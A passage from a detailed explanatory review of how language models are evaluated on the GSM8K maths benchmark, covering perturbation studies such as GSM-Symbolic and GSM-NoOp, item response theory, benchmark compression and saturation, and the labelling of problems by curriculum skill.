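The problems in GSM1k are entirely new, so a drop in accuracy can't show which feature of the old problems a model depended on. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, tried to find out in *GSM-Symbolic* by making smaller changes. They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. A template for Janet's ducks, for example, would have blanks for her name, the number of eggs, the eggs eaten and baked, and the price, with a rule that she can't use more eggs than she has. Filling in each template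 50 times gave 50 sets of 100 problems.

The table shows some of their 2024 results. The columns for added clauses and irrelevant details come from harder versions of the same templates.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
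| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered most models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between sets of problems that needed the same reasoning. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning.

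The variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that solves about 79% of problems will score higher on some sets of 100 than on others by chance. If a model had an independent 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or 4.1 points. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The spread shows that Gemma makes mistakes, as its average already did.

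The drops led to a dispute about statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact and found that, for most models, the 50 new scores differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the original score comes from a sample of only 100 problems and so has its own margin of error. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix to the later version of their paper that the drops are not statistically significant under that assumption.

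Most models scored lower on the rewritten problems. But all the models answered the same 100 original problems, so if those happen to be a little easier than their variants, all the scores would fall together. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the rewritten problems tend to be larger. They re-tested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows each template its own level of difficulty, and found significant changes in only eight. Adjusting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in half of those.

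The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused the drop. Gemma 2B did better on the variants relative to the originals when it listed the given quantities before solving. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a Mistral model specialised in maths, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. Their tests may have missed real drops of a few points, because each template has only one original problem to compare with its 50 variants. They also tested no model above 30 billion parameters.

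Newer results conflict. *Adaptive Coopetition* (Huang, Miin and colleagues, 2025) excluded GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic because its method, in which several models criticise one another's work, had saturated on both. But *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) found that new numbers cut accuracy on GSM8K problems by 12 to 26 points. It tested DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, all far stronger than most of the open models in the 2024 study.

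Barker and colleagues automated the rewriting. A language model turned each problem into a formula, proposed new numbers and listed the words to change. Ordinary code then made the edits and calculated the new answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36.

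Part of the drop may come from the method. Barker and colleagues rewrote only problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. Some of those answers will have been lucky, so GPT-OSS would do worse on a second try even with the numbers unchanged. They used 1,885 GSM8K problems, more than the test set contains, so some must be training problems, which the models may have seen before. The rewriting may also have introduced errors, since the checks were mostly automatic, and Barker and colleagues describe them as practical filters, not proof that each new problem is sound.

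Most scores stayed near or above 98% on two older collections of shorter, more regular problems. This is equally consistent with a weakness in the models and a weakness in the rewriting, since longer problems leave more room for mistakes in both. Solving a sample of the failed problems by hand would show how much each contributes.

Whatever the true size of the drop, changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the steps of its solution. Every variant of the duck problem is solved by subtracting the eggs Janet uses from the total and multiplying the rest by a price. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 problems, but they cover at most 100 skill combinations, the same ones as the 100 original problems. The 50 variants of each original help researchers detect rare failures, but they can't show how models do on combinations missing from the original 100.

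### Longer versions of a problem

Adding clauses changes a problem's structure. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. In the version with one added clause, the price falls again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. The version with two added clauses also includes a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18.

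As the table shows, the smaller models did much worse on the longer problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that accuracy fell faster with each added clause and took this as further evidence against genuine reasoning. But, as they acknowledge, a clause isn't the same as a step. The original phone problem takes four calculations (one subtraction, two multiplications and an addition), and the first extra clause brings the total to seven. A steeper fall is unsurprising if the problems get longer that quickly.

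The strongest model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 92.7% on the variants of ordinary length and 94.0% on those with two extra clauses, so even in 2024 not every language model did worse on longer problems. For weaker models, the longer problems are more informative than problems with only new numbers, because they test combinations that GSM8K's originals may not contain. But each length has at most 100 new combinations, all of which extend existing problems.

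### Details that don't matter

The most widely discussed result in the Apple study came from a version called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem has an extra statement that shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

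Adding an irrelevant statement to the problems lowered accuracy by as much as 65 points, and GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%. Showing the models eight solved variants of the same problem, without the irrelevant statement, didn't generally restore their accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them.

Another explanation is that the models made a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted. People who set maths problems usually mention a number because it matters, and GSM8K problems seldom include an unnecessary one. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to test this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

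Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers took 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic and had Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant detail to each, which gave 945 usable problems. The models' scores on these fell almost exactly as in the 2024 study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judge whether each detail was truly irrelevant, and kept only the 117 problems that passed. On those, scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

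Some of the discarded details clearly affected the answer. One, added to a problem about a basketball player's points, was that three of his baskets were later confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which changes the total. One detail that passed was that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later month.

But GPT-5.5 also rejected details that a careful reader would ignore, such as the price of an item in last month's sale. A similar detail misled o1-preview in the Apple study. A question gave today's prices for school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and the model took 10% off the bill. By removing such details as ambiguous, the filter may have removed some fair tests along with the unfair ones.

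The drops were still indistinguishable from zero under a looser filter, in which Claude Opus judged the details and kept 36% of them instead of 12%. However, the two judges agreed only modestly (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both are also language models, which may tend to call a detail irrelevant if it is the sort that language models ignore. Human judges would avoid this problem. Giving the questions to schoolchildren would also help, since neither study measured how often people subtract the small kiwis.

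The re-test shows that adding irrelevant details to a problem isn't enough by itself to make recent models fail, so the 65-point drops are poor evidence of what they can do now. With only 117 problems under the strict filter, the re-test could easily miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points. GSM-NoOp adds variety by requiring one more skill, recognising what to leave out, but the problems' other steps remain the same.

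### Problems written by a program

All these experiments rely on imitating or editing problems that people wrote. Tian Ye and colleagues instead used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school problems from scratch. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program builds a random network of quantities, some of which depend on others, then writes a sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and asks for one of the results. Because the program keeps the network, it can check every step of a solution as well as the answer.

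In one iGSM problem, paraphrased here, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant, and asks how many organs a salt marsh has. There are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 ilea. All arithmetic in iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14, the answer.

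Ye and colleagues estimate that iGSM can produce more than 90 trillion solution structures, not counting changes to names, numbers or sentence order. However, its wording is repetitive and its problems test a narrow range of skills. A program like iGSM can also generate new problems for every test, so that memorised answers are useless, and can make them longer than any in the training data.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a small, 124-million-parameter model on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones. They marked a solution as valid only if each step used the right quantities and the arithmetic was correct.

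| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid solution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, nearly a third of the correct answers came with invalid steps. In just over half of those cases, the solution was readable and its arithmetic correct, but a step used the wrong quantity or one that didn't exist in the problem. In the manatee problem, for example, a model could add the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea and still get the right answer, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands.

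The team also trained models on deliberately bad solutions. One model, trained on solutions to other problems, wrote steps unrelated to the question but still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. A model that wrote no steps got 88%. Most of these successes came on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, the two models got only about 20% and 25% right, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on proper solutions, so good steps help when a problem is long.

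The share of correct answers reached through invalid steps could be much lower on GSM8K. iGSM keeps only remainders, so wrong steps often give the right answer by chance, and a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to leading models, which are thousands of times larger and were trained on far more varied text. Still, a correct final number on GSM8K does not guarantee that the steps behind it were sound.

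## Statistics on individual problems

A solve rate is the share of problems a model answers correctly, and it doesn't show which ones. If ten models each miss 60 problems, their scores are the same whether they all miss the same 60 or each miss a different 60. Researchers tell these cases apart with a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each problem, in which 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

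### Difficulty and discrimination

The response matrix below is invented. Four of its items are familiar (the 9 loaves at $2 each, Natalia's clips, Janet's ducks and the 60-minute phone call). The answer key for the fifth item is wrong.

| | Loaves | Clips | Ducks | Phone call | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
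| Model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of models that solve it | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination | none | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.77 |

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that solve it. Discrimination measures whether the models that do well on the rest of the test also solve the item. In the table, it is the correlation between the models' results on the item and their totals on the other four. The ducks and phone call items separate the better models from the worse ones. The item with the wrong answer key has negative discrimination, because only the weakest model makes the mistake that matches the key. The loaves item has no discrimination value, because every model got the same result, so the correlation is undefined.

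*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, reports both statistics for real benchmarks. On one item from the general-knowledge test MMLU, the correlation was 0.84. On two others it was near zero or negative, which can indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. The paper also reports that many items in MMLU-Pro, a newer version designed to be harder, were very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. A benchmark's average score does not show either finding.

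The researchers argue that anyone who publishes a score should also publish the results for each item. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million responses by 444 models to more than 160,000 items. They respond to the objection that publishing items and responses makes contamination worse by arguing that developers need to know the test items to filter them out of training data, and that sensitive results can be released after a delay. The objection matters little for GSM8K because its questions and answers have been public since 2021.

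Results on individual problems also allow fairer comparisons between two models. The saturation index treats the models' scores as if they came from separate tests. Suppose one model misses 40 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, another misses 66, and 30 of the misses are on the same problems. The models then differ on only 46 problems, 10 missed only by the first and 36 only by the second. The standard error of the gap is about √46, or 6.8 problems. That is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.76 for separate tests. The gap of 26 problems is therefore 3.8 standard errors instead of 2.6, which is much stronger evidence that the first model is really better.

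### Item response theory

The share of models that solve an item depends on which models happened to try it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, separates the two by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together. Its two-parameter version gives the probability of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability that the model answers the item correctly.
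- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply P rises as ability passes b.

On an item with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1, a model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of answering correctly and a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance. If a = 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much better evidence of which model is which.

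The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them, for example by setting the models' average ability to 0. Conventions differ between papers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies a by 1.702, so its discrimination values are smaller than those above for the same curve.

A computer program estimates all these numbers by searching for the values that make the observed matrix most probable. If every model solves an item, its b has no finite estimate, because lowering b always improves the fit. The data show that the item is easy for these models but not how easy. Likewise, the best estimate of ability for a model that solves every item is infinite. Researchers either leave such cases out or add an assumption that extreme values are unlikely, which then partly determines the estimate.

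Researchers also disagree about how many parameters to fit for each item. The one-parameter version of item response theory gives every item the same discrimination. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used it because richer versions gave odd results. For instance, a four-parameter version placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the two-parameter version to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each one, a large variation that the one-parameter version leaves out.

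The choice among the richer item response models hardly matters for predicting GSM8K scores. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) tried models with two, three and four parameters on 350 GSM8K items, and all three reconstructed language models' full scores with the same typical error of 1.4 percentage points. The third parameter allows for lucky guesses, which are rare when the answer can be any whole number. All these models assume that a stronger language model is more likely than a weaker one to solve any given item. Some newer methods relax this assumption, as in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026).

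### Why easy items say little

An item is useful for measuring ability if small differences in ability change the chance of a right answer, and if luck plays little part in the result. The slope of the curve, aP(1 − P), measures the first. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result, P(1 − P), measures the second. Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

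With a = 1, an item provides 0.25 units of information about a model with a 50% chance of solving it, 0.048 for a model with a 95% chance, and 0.0099 for a model with a 99% chance. About 25 items at 99% provide as much information as one at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so an item that a model almost never solves is as uninformative as one it almost always solves.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table applies this to a test of 1,319 items, assuming for simplicity that they all have a = 1 and the same difficulty.

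| Solve rate | Information per item | Information in the whole test | Standard error of ability | Extra right answers if ability rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 330 | 0.06 | 162 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 211 | 0.07 | 90 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 63 | 0.13 | 25 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 13 | 0.28 | 5 |

An improvement that would give a model scoring 50% another 162 right answers gives a model scoring 99% only 5 more, and chance alone moves the latter's count by about 4. Measuring a 99% model as precisely as this test measures a 50% model would take about 33,000 items of the same kind. In 2021 the best system solved 55% of GSM8K, close to the 50% at which a test is most informative.

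Real items differ in difficulty, so most of the information about a strong model's ability comes from a few hard ones. If a model has a 99% chance of solving each of 1,200 items and a 50% chance on each of the other 119, its expected score is 94.6%. The 119 harder items make up 9% of the test but provide 71% of the information about the model's ability. For strong models, a few mistakes in the answer key therefore matter much more if they fall among the hard items.

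A benchmark can avoid this only if it has items near the ability of the models that take it. *GIM* (2026) describes a new benchmark on which the strongest model has an ability of about 1.63 and many items are more difficult than that, so it is far from saturated. Some tests choose each question to suit the model. They estimate its ability from its answers so far, then pick the most informative item left. This takes fewer questions, but it can't help if the collection has no items that are hard enough.

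### GSM8K's items and weaker models

Both large item-level studies of GSM8K use Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of thousands of publicly downloadable models. Its organisers published each model's result on every item.

Kipnis and colleagues collected results for 6,702 models on all 1,319 test problems and excluded 634 models that had solved none. They removed any item that the remaining models solved more than 95% of the time on average. GSM8K had no such items, while ARC, a set of school science questions, had 103 out of about 1,170, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely end to a story, had 2,729 out of about 10,000. The only GSM8K items they dropped were 13 on which success was unrelated to a model's total score.

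GSM8K was not saturated for the models on this leaderboard, even though the best models elsewhere were already solving about 95% of it. Many of the leaderboard's models were small or poorly trained, and their failures separated the easier problems from the harder ones.

Kordi and colleagues fitted the one-parameter version to the results of 5,870 models, then divided the 1,319 items into ten equal groups by difficulty. In one item from the second-easiest group, Scotland has 220 castles, 40% of them are ruins and half of the ruins are unmanned, and the task is to find the number of unmanned ruins (44).

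When Kordi and colleagues recalculated the difficulty ranking with random subsets of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the models, the new rankings had correlations of at least 0.998 with the original. The ranking also applies to some newer models, since two from the Qwen3 family that were not used in the calculation did worse on the harder groups.

The Spearman correlation between a GSM8K problem's difficulty and the number of steps in its solution was 0.49, the strongest link found for that dataset. On the competition problems in MATH, it was −0.08. More steps tend to make a GSM8K problem harder, but they account for only about a quarter of the variation in the difficulty ranking. The rest could come from the particular skills a problem requires, awkward wording, large numbers or errors in the answer key, and the ranking doesn't show which.

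Kordi and colleagues checked the answer key and found five mislabelled problems in the hardest tenth of the test set, less than 4% of that group. They concluded that such errors don't explain why these problems are hard. That is right for the leaderboard's models, which miss many sound problems too. But a model that scores 96.7% misses only about 43 problems, so five wrong answers in the key could account for more than a tenth of its misses. Vendrow and colleagues found one good question with a wrong answer in their sample of 300, which would suggest about four in the whole test set. Finding five in the hardest tenth alone hints that wrong answers are concentrated there, although both counts are small.

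Discrimination, which measures how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, is a less reliable statistic than difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) covers 102 models on MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. If the mathematics determined discrimination, items that discriminate well in English should also do so in Japanese. But the average correlation in discrimination between languages was only 0.10, and between English and Japanese it was slightly negative. The paper concludes that discrimination depends on the surface features of the wording.

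Noise may be part of the reason. Takayama and Shimizu point out that the precision of an item's statistics depends mainly on how many different models tried it, and that estimates from tens or hundreds of models are much less precise than those from large human testing samples. Running the same model again doesn't add to the number of different models. Kipnis and colleagues acknowledge that many models on public leaderboards are adapted versions of one another. Even thousands of models may therefore amount to far fewer independent ones.

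### How few items reproduce the ranking

If many items give the same information about models, a few of them should be enough to predict a model's score on the full benchmark. Finding such a subset is called benchmark compression.

Kipnis and colleagues first picked 350 GSM8K items by trying 10,000 random selections, then estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination. They divided the range of abilities into bands and kept the most informative item for each. This left 237 items, 18% of the test, which predicted the full scores of models left out of the calculation with a typical error of 1.8 points. When they repeated the procedure without those 237, they found another 249 that worked equally well. The best random selection of 237 items did slightly better than theirs, so careful choice helped only a little. GSM8K was the hardest of their six benchmarks to compress, since the others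 needed between 93 and 154 items, but they didn't establish why.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, tried much smaller subsets. They grouped similar problems using the internal activations of ten models, which are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They then used one typical problem from each group to estimate how 80 other models would do on the whole of GSM8K. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings.

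| Items used | Chosen with internal activations | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.763 | 0.702 |
| 20 | 0.872 | 0.815 |
| 50 | 0.938 | 0.917 |

Fifty random problems are nearly enough to rank these models, because the models differ a lot. Even with the 50 chosen problems, the estimated scores were off by 3.2 points on average. The first and fifth scores on LLM Reference's list are only 2.5 points apart, so the method can't rank the top models.

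The choice of the ten starting models also matters. Averaged over five benchmarks, with 30 items each, the correlation was 0.868 for a mixed group of strong and weak models and 0.778 for a group of only strong models. Using only strong models raised the average error from 4.9 points to 9.2. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of ability. It also fits the information formula, since strong models fail few items, which leaves little data on how the items differ.

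Kipnis and colleagues describe benchmark items as partly redundant, meaning that the 1,082 items they left out add little to a ranking of models by total score. Those items may still require different skills from the 237 they kept. If good models solve both a problem about percentages and a problem about elapsed time, and poor models miss both, either problem could replace the other in a ranking, but not in a study of what models can do.

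### Measuring ability beyond the ceiling

Item response theory also gives a simple account of why scores flatten. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how ability grows with the computation used to train a model, using 6,612 checkpoints (copies of models saved at various stages of training) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount to θ. Once they had estimated the questions' difficulty, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to place a new model on the line.

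If each tenfold increase adds 2 to a model's ability, a model that starts with a 50% chance on items with a = 1 will go on to solve 88%, then 98%, then 99.8% of them. Its ability grows by the same amount each time, but judging by the score alone, progress seems to have almost stopped.

Truong and colleagues got more information from each question by recording the probability that a model gives to the correct option instead of just a right or wrong answer. GSM8K has no options, but one can ask a model the same question many times and record how often it succeeds. Repeated attempts can distinguish a model that solves a problem 95% of the time from one that solves it 99.9% of the time, although both will usually score 1 in a single run. Truong and colleagues tried this in a smaller experiment with 12 models and 120 questions, using up to 2,500 attempts per question, and they call this part of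 their evidence preliminary.

Another approach is to examine how models reach their right answers. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs and elsewhere simulated saturation with older results in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they called an item saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict newer models' ability on the remaining, harder items from only those models' correct solutions to the saturated ones.

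The best method was to have a language model compare two solutions at a time and judge which came from the more capable model. Its average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model was as able as the average earlier one. Correct solutions therefore contain information about a model's ability that is lost when each is simply scored as 1.

The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity. In maths, the error fell from 1.32 to 0.42, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The method also failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the data. The judges underestimated those models' maths ability by 2 to 3 units, perhaps because the solutions were unlike any used to calibrate the method. GSM8K wasn't among the benchmarks, and even a perfect version of the method wouldn't show which skills GSM8K problems require,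 because it predicts a single ability for each model.

### Identical columns

In the invented matrix, the two best models both solved the problems about the loaves, the clips, the ducks and the phone call. If these were the only models tested, the four columns would be identical, even though the loaves problem needs one calculation and the phone call problem needs four.

Strong models' real results on GSM8K look much the same. The eleven best models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made at most 33 errors in total on the 274 cleaned problems, so at least 241 problems were solved by all eleven. At least 272 were solved by both of the top two models.

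Such a matrix shows that the difficulty spread is narrow for these models, but it doesn't measure skill coverage or structural diversity. If one test had 1,319 stories that all require 9 × 2, and another had 1,319 problems that each combine skills in a different way, a model that solves everything would produce the same row of 1s on both. No statistic calculated from those rows could distinguish the tests.

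A wide spread in difficulty does not show that the problems are varied, either. A test made up only of multiplying longer and longer numbers could have a wide spread, with every model failing at a different length, and still cover a single skill.

Patterns in models' failures can reveal something about the items. OpenEval grouped a set of simple deduction puzzles from the benchmark bAbI, such as working out what Emily the wolf is afraid of, by which models got them right. One group held all the puzzles whose answer was "sheep", another held nearly all the "wolf" puzzles, and a third held most of the "mouse" and "cat" puzzles. Models' results therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, as well as on their ability to deduce the answer. These groups could not have appeared if every model had solved every puzzle.

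Testing weaker models can bring back such patterns in GSM8K, as the leaderboard data show. An item gives 25 times as much information about a model that solves it half the time as about one that solves it 99% of the time. But that information is about the weaker model, and a stronger model may fail for a different reason. A small model may miss the phone-call problem because it multiplies badly, whereas a strong model's rare failure may come from misreading when the price changes. Even for the weaker models, a column of 0s and 1s records only which models failed. Someone has to read the problem to identify the skills it requires.

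## Labelling the problems by skill

Labelling problems by skill is slow to do by hand. In *MathFish* (Lucy, August and colleagues, 2024), sixteen teachers judged whether maths problems matched a given entry in the school curriculum, and each problem took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, one teacher would need about 220 hours to check GSM8K's 1,319 test problems against a single entry. Researchers who want labels for the whole test therefore use a language model to assign them.

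The model labelling the problems needs a list of skills to choose from. Some researchers borrow a list that educators wrote for schools, and others have a model write one after reading the problems. Researchers need a list from outside the test to find the skills that the test leaves out.

### GSM8K and the American curriculum

Lucy and colleagues used the Common Core, a set of standards for what American pupils should learn in each grade from kindergarten through high school. Their version has 385 standards, grouped into clusters within broad domains such as geometry. One fourth-grade standard, for example, covers multistep word problems with whole numbers, including problems where the pupil must decide what to do with a remainder.

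They used GPT-4 to tag the problems, giving it three worked examples before each one. It chose the domains that fitted the problem, then the clusters within those domains, then the standards within those clusters. At each level it could also answer "none".

Lucy and colleagues tested GPT-4's tagging on problems that the publishers of two curricula had already labelled. GPT-4 chose exactly the same standards as the publisher for 4.8% of the problems, and at least one of the right standards for 50.2%. It chose about three standards per problem, while the publishers averaged 1.66. After taking a wrong branch of the tree, it backed out by answering "none" only 17.4% of the time.

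The tagger's wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. Of the standards it chose, 80.5% were in the right domain and 44.9% in the right grade. It therefore identifies a problem's general area fairly well but the exact skill poorly.

The tagger matched problems in GSM8K's test set to 32.2% of all K-12 standards (about 124 of 385) and to 56.1% of the standards from kindergarten to fifth grade. The three domains it chose most often were Operations and Algebraic Thinking (36.0%), Expressions and Equations (25.8%), and Ratios and Proportional Relationships (21.8%). Only the first is a primary-school domain in the Common Core. The other two start in sixth grade, so by this measure some of GSM8K's "grade school" maths is above primary level.

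The tagger most often assigned the fourth-grade standard on multi-step word problems, which it gave to 250 problems. It gave 200 problems a second-grade standard on adding and subtracting within 100, and 190 a third-grade standard on two-step problems. The percentages Lucy and colleagues report with these counts imply a total of 1,206 problems, so the tagger apparently found no suitable standard for the other 113.

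Much of what GSM8K leaves out is material its makers never meant to include. For example, the high-school standards ask pupils to prove theorems about angles, which a problem with a single whole number as its answer cannot test. The K-5 figure matters more, because it suggests that GSM8K has no problems for nearly half of the primary-school standards. Lucy and colleagues conclude that GSM8K may be linguistically diverse without covering a complete or diverse set of skills.

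### How tagging errors affect coverage

A standard counts as covered if even one problem is labelled with it, so a few wrong labels can change a coverage figure a lot. If a test really covers 85 of the 385 standards, or 22%, and the tagger makes 100 mistakes spread evenly at random over the other 300, those mistakes would add about 85 standards and double the estimated coverage to 44%.

GPT-4's wrong labels were usually close to the correct ones, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Missed labels lower the estimate, but a standard is left out only if the tagger misses it on every problem that requires it. The figures of 32.2% and 56.1% are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

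Another experiment suggests that GPT-4 accepts matches too readily. The group had three language models write 300 problems for given standards, then asked GPT-4 and the teachers whether each problem fully matched its standard. GPT-4 approved 96% of the problems it had written, and the teachers approved 52% of them. A teacher rejected one problem, about 11 beads and 12 beads, because its total is 23 and the first-grade standard it was written for covers sums up to 20. Another failed because it involved only addition and its standard also covers subtraction.

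Still, the tags on GSM8K carry some information. Lucy and colleagues tested seven models from three families and found that solve rates fell as the grade of the tagged standards rose. The larger models did better overall, but their solve rates fell about as steeply as those of the smaller ones. Random tags would not produce this pattern. The higher-grade skills themselves may not have caused the failures, because problems with those tags may also take more steps, and longer GSM8K problems tend to be harder. The seven models date from 2024 or earlier. A model that solves 97% of the test can show little decline from one grade to the next, however good the tags are.

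### Short numbers and few units

Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laying the Foundation First?*, examined how well GSM8K's test set covers two basic skills, arithmetic and unit conversion. They found that the problems varied well in the number of steps, the types of operation and the mix of whole numbers and decimals. But most of the numbers were short, and only 61 of the 1,319 problems (4.6%) required converting units. Three of those involved length, five mass and two power.

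Huang and colleagues then wrote programs to make a harder version. One program replaced the numbers in a problem with longer ones and recalculated the answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. In one new problem, a raspberry bush has 911 clusters of 637 fruit each and 797 loose fruit, so the total is 911 × 637 + 797 = 581,104. Another program changed the unit of the answer, for example from metres to kilometres, which raised the number of conversion problems to 116.

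After training on ordinary word problems, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral solved 38.7% and 55.7% of the original test, respectively. The table shows how they did on the harder problems after three kinds of training.

| Training | Llama 2, longer numbers | Llama 2, unit conversion | Mistral, longer numbers | Mistral, unit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems only | 13.6% | 6.0% | 20.4% | 21.6% |
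| Word problems mixed with drills in the skill | 13.8% | 8.6% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| The same, then word problems whose solutions use the drilled method | 28.1% | 20.7% | 36.6% | 40.5% |

The arithmetic drills raised Llama 2's accuracy on difficult multiplications from 23% to 93%, but the model hardly improved on word problems until it had also seen solutions that used the drilled method, such as splitting 12 × 43.5 into 12 × 40, 12 × 3 and 12 × 0.5. A model may have a skill in isolation but not use it when a problem requires it.

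These scores are out of date, since both models came out in 2023 and much better ones of the same size have replaced them. The description of GSM8K still holds because the problems haven't changed. Skill labels can also hide how hard a calculation is. In two-step calculations with GSM8K's original numbers, Llama 2 was about as accurate when multiplication was involved (44%) as when it only had to add and subtract (43%). With longer numbers, its accuracy fell to 15% with multiplication and 32% without. The label "multiplication" fits both 9 × 2 and 911 × 637, so a high solve rate on problems with that label may show only that a model can multiply small numbers.

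### Lists drawn up from GSM8K itself

Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, labelled problems by skill so that they could show a model worked examples that used the same skill as the problem it was about to solve. They first had GPT-4 name one skill for each of about 7,000 GSM8K training problems, which produced roughly 500 names. GPT-4 then merged similar names into broader groups and relabelled the problems.

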